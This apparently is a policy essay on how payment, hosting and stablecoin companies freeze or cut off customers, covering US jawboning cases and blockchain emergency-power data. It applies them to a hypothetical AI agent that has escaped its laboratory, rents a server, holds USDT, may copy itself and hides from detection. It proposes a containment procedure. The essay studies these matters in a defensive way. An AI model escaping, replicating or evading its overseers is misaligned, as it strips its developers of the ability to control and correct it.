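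No court had ruled on that claim, and nobody had ordered the companies to act. WikiLeaks later said that the payment blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue, and in 2011 it began accepting bitcoin. In 2013, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor, Visa's local partner, to resume processing the donations because Valitor had broken a contract. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose US defence documents. So the suspicion had some basis, but the companies acted on it more than 13 years before any conviction.

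Outsiders can't tell whether AWS would have removed WikiLeaks if Senator Joe Lieberman's office hadn't contacted it. Lieberman couldn't order the removal, but as a committee chairman he could hold hearings and propose laws. No US court examined whether his office had gone too far.

### Persuasion and coercion in US law

Two later cases show where US courts draw the line. In both, officials pressed financial companies to drop a customer whose speech they disliked.

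The first concerned Backpage, a classified advertising website with an "adult" section. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and MasterCard on official stationery, asking them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy advertisements on such sites. He cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact person within a week. Both companies soon cut off payments for all advertisements on Backpage, including those for flats and ordinary jobs.

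In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart*, a federal appeals court prohibited Sheriff Dart from using any "formal or informal" action to coerce companies that served Backpage.com. Posner (2015) wrote for the court that a sheriff may denounce a website but may not threaten the companies that serve it in order to suppress protected speech. It didn't matter that Dart had no power to prosecute Visa himself, because he could urge others to. Visa swore it had not felt threatened, but one of its employees had privately written that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail".

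Posner also explained why such large companies gave in to a county sheriff. Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was $135 million, while Visa and MasterCard together had more than $22 billion, so even all of Backpage's revenue would have been only about 0.6% of theirs. A stablecoin issuer has even less reason to defend a small wallet. At an assumed yield of 4%, the reserves behind 200 USDT earn Tether $8 a year. EFF, which filed a brief in the case, was also concerned about the power financial companies have over what people can say online.

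Federal authorities seized Backpage in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution. This doesn't undermine the ruling, because the court objected to Dart's method, which would also have worked against a lawful business.

In the second case, the National Rifle Association (NRA) sued Maria Vullo, who had regulated banks and insurers in New York. According to the Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw (2024), the NRA alleged that she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters urging all the banks and insurers she regulated to review their ties with the NRA.

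The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution. A plaintiff must show conduct that, in context, a reasonable person could understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat. The NRA's insurance programmes had broken New York law, but that didn't protect Vullo.

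The NRA itself gained little from this. On remand, the appeals court held that Vullo had immunity from damages. SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records that the Supreme Court declined in February 2026 to review the case again, which left her shielded from personal liability (Foretek, 2026, *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*). A court may therefore be more useful for stopping ongoing pressure than for compensating the victim.

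Victims also have to prove that the pressure caused the cut-off. In April 2026 a federal judge in Chicago found that the plaintiffs in one case probably could. Facebook had removed a group, and Apple had removed an app, that people used to report sightings of immigration agents. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment in Getting Apple and Google to Block* (2026) reproduces part of the decision. Both companies had previously reviewed the content and left it up, then removed it after officials contacted them. Law & Crime's *Trump admin violated First Amendment by forcing Facebook and Apple to remove* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals. The owner of a self-held wallet would struggle to produce evidence of a similar reversal, because the issuer has usually never reviewed the wallet before freezing it.

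### An official phones an issuer

If an official phones Circle and asks it to freeze a wallet that a rogue agent seems to be using, the legal position depends on what the official says and why.

| What the official does | Reason for wanting the freeze | Likely position under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Presents evidence and asks for a freeze | The agent seems to have stolen money | Lawful persuasion, and Circle may decline |
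| Threatens Circle's licence if it refuses | The agent seems to have stolen money | Coercion, but probably no violation, because the aim isn't to suppress speech |
| Threatens Circle's licence if it refuses | The agent publishes criticism of the official's agency, and a person runs it | Probably a violation of that person's rights |
| Offers to overlook Circle's late filings | The same criticism | Probably also a violation |

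The second row follows from Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion in the NRA case. She stressed that coercing a third party doesn't by itself violate the First Amendment, because enforcing the law often involves coercion. The wallet's owner might have a different claim, that the government had in effect seized her money through Circle without a warrant. That claim would be difficult to make if Circle could show that it had decided independently.

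New legislation may do little to change this. *jawboning*, a Techdirt series by Masnick and Gellis, describes a bill that Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz released in June 2026 to stop officials from pressuring companies to suppress online speech. The bill's title refers to "Networked Expression", so it would probably not help someone whose wallet an issuer froze over a suspected theft.

US law therefore restrains officials who want to silence someone, but it leaves the company wide discretion over a suspected rogue agent.

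### Scope and authority

Blockchain networks have faced a similar choice about emergency powers. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, classify these powers by how much they affect and who can use them. A power can affect a whole network, one asset, one application, one feature of an application, or a single account. It can belong to a few key holders, a delegated council with a limited mandate, or the whole community through a vote. Tether freezes single accounts and needs only its own key holders to do it. A delegated council froze ether on Arbitrum.

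Elem and Talmon express the trade-off as an expected cost:

$$C + \sum_h \Pr(h)\,\bigl(T \cdot D_h + B\bigr)$$

C is the loss of trust from having the power, even if nobody uses it. Pr(h) is the probability of an incident of type h, D<sub>h</sub> is the damage it does per minute, and T is the number of minutes until someone stops it. B is the one-time harm the intervention does to bystanders.

The value of speed varies widely in this model. The Binance thieves converted about $786 million in roughly an hour, or $13 million a minute. At that pace, a 30-minute response would cost about $390 million and a 75-minute one about $980 million. An agent with a surplus of $50 a day would gain about $1 in 30 minutes and $2.60 in 75. A company could take a day to consider freezing that agent's wallet and lose very little. Cutting off its server is more urgent if the agent is copying itself. The model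 doesn't capture this well, because it assumes constant damage per minute, while each new copy can make more copies.

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency power could have helped in 601 of them, with losses of $9.6 billion. Someone used such a power in 130. They then examined 52 well-documented interventions in detail:

| Who triggered the intervention | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
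|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A delegated council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A community vote | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

"Success" appears to mean the share of the money at risk that people saved or recovered. Elem and Talmon conclude that councils are the "sweet spot" between speed and accountability. The ordering by speed is believable, but nine council cases are too few to establish that councils contain more damage, and key holders may have faced the fastest attacks.

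The figure for votes is even less comparable, as Elem and Talmon acknowledge. After a theft on a network called Sui in 2025, the computers that run the network first blocked the thief's addresses. A vote to return the money passed later, with 90.9% of the voting stake in favor. The vote counts as a success, but there would have been much less money to return without the earlier block.

The times also start at the first credible alert or at detection, not at the start of the attack. In the 2022 theft from the Ronin network, nobody noticed for six days. The data therefore measure only how long people take to act once they know something is wrong. With a rogue agent that hides, the delay would also include the time needed to detect it.

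Narrow interventions did at least as well as broad ones. Those aimed at an account or a feature had a median success of 25.8%, compared with 10.0% for those aimed at an application or a network, and were slightly faster (90 minutes against 114). But narrow measures can fail too. On the Sonic network, freezing a thief's account failed to save 78.5% of the funds, because the thief had signed approvals that let another address move them. Such approvals wouldn't let another address move frozen USDT.

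### One emergency procedure

The procedure described here combines existing proposals and practices. No company is known to have adopted all of it, and the time limits are suggestions. Under the procedure, a company can impose a cut-off immediately but must justify it soon afterwards, and someone outside the company must approve any extension.

The company would publish its criteria in advance, as Elem and Talmon recommend for blockchain networks. The criteria might require an exact address or machine, a named reporter, and evidence of theft, intrusion or an operator's loss of control. Publishing them would answer the complaint that Cloudflare rarely pointed to an existing rule, and it would not slow the response to an incident. A capable agent could read the criteria too, but it could avoid meeting most of them only by stopping the behavior they describe.

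Suppose a laboratory finds at 14:00 on a Monday that one of its agents has escaped. The agent is running on a rented server and has 30,000 USDT in a self-held wallet. The laboratory contacts the host and Tether.

1. **A short hold on stated evidence, by 14:15.** An employee calls the laboratory back on a number already on file, writes down the evidence and orders a hold of 24 hours. The host stops the server but keeps a copy of its disk. This is meant to prevent another six-hour wait like the one in the Drift case. The call guards against false reports. It costs perhaps 15 minutes, which would have cost nearly $200 million at the pace of the Binance theft but can cost at most $30,000 here. Companies could shorten it by verifying regular reporters in advance.

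2. **A second reviewer, within 24 hours.** Someone who didn't order the hold, and who doesn't manage the company's business with the customer or its competitors, checks the evidence. If the reviewer doesn't confirm the hold, it ends. This guards against decisions like the one Prince made in a bad mood, and against automated mistakes like Google's suspension of Railway. The reviewer also checks whether the address is a shared one, like Zama's. The review doesn't delay the hold, but an innocent customer may lose a day. Tether would have to keep two signers on call, or its usual wait for a second signature could delay the hold itself by hours.

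3. **Notice and reasons, by Tuesday at 14:00.** The company tells the customer what it did, on whose report and under which rule, and names a person who can reverse it. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, speaking on Douek's podcast, pointed out that infrastructure companies often have no connection to the people they affect. Tether could therefore publish the notice on a page that anyone can search by address. This is for holders who, like Conduit, get no explanation from the issuer. The notice comes after the hold, so it doesn't give the agent time to move that money. It could warn the agent to move money elsewhere, so the company might withhold some details for a few days.

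4. **Automatic expiry after 14 days, unless a court or authorised agency confirms the hold.** A new hold would need new evidence. This prevents open-ended freezes like Conduit's. Elem and Talmon likewise recommend that emergency bodies regularly renew their mandates, and they warn that temporary powers tend to persist. A limit of 14 days would just have covered the wait for a court order after the Binance theft. Expiry doesn't slow the first response, but a slow court could let a thief get the money back. USDT's blacklist has no timer, so Tether would have to lift each freeze itself or change its code.

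5. **A public log.** The company records each hold, the type of requester, the reason and the outcome. Outsiders could then see how many holds follow official requests, how many the company reverses, and whether it treats its partners more gently. The ADL has asked Cloudflare for fuller reporting of complaints about its shielding service. A log takes staff time but doesn't delay a hold. Police may need to keep an entry secret during an investigation, so the company would delay that entry up to a fixed limit.

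During the 14 days, the customer could also appeal to an independent body. In Techdirt's *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation*, internet policy expert Konstantinos Komaitis proposed an "Infrastructure Appeals Panel", funded by many infrastructure companies, that would review their decisions about content. Such a panel could also handle disputed freezes and takedowns, though it would need technical staff and the power to end a hold. Komaitis warned that a panel without authority would create false accountability.

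The hardest case for this procedure is an agent that nobody controls but that has earned its money legally. A court needs a legal ground to confirm a hold, and there may not be one. Tether would then have to release the 30,000 USDT after 14 days to a wallet that only the agent can use. The host's position is easier, because it can end the contract under its ordinary terms and give the disk to the laboratory. The agent then doesn't start running again when the hold expires.
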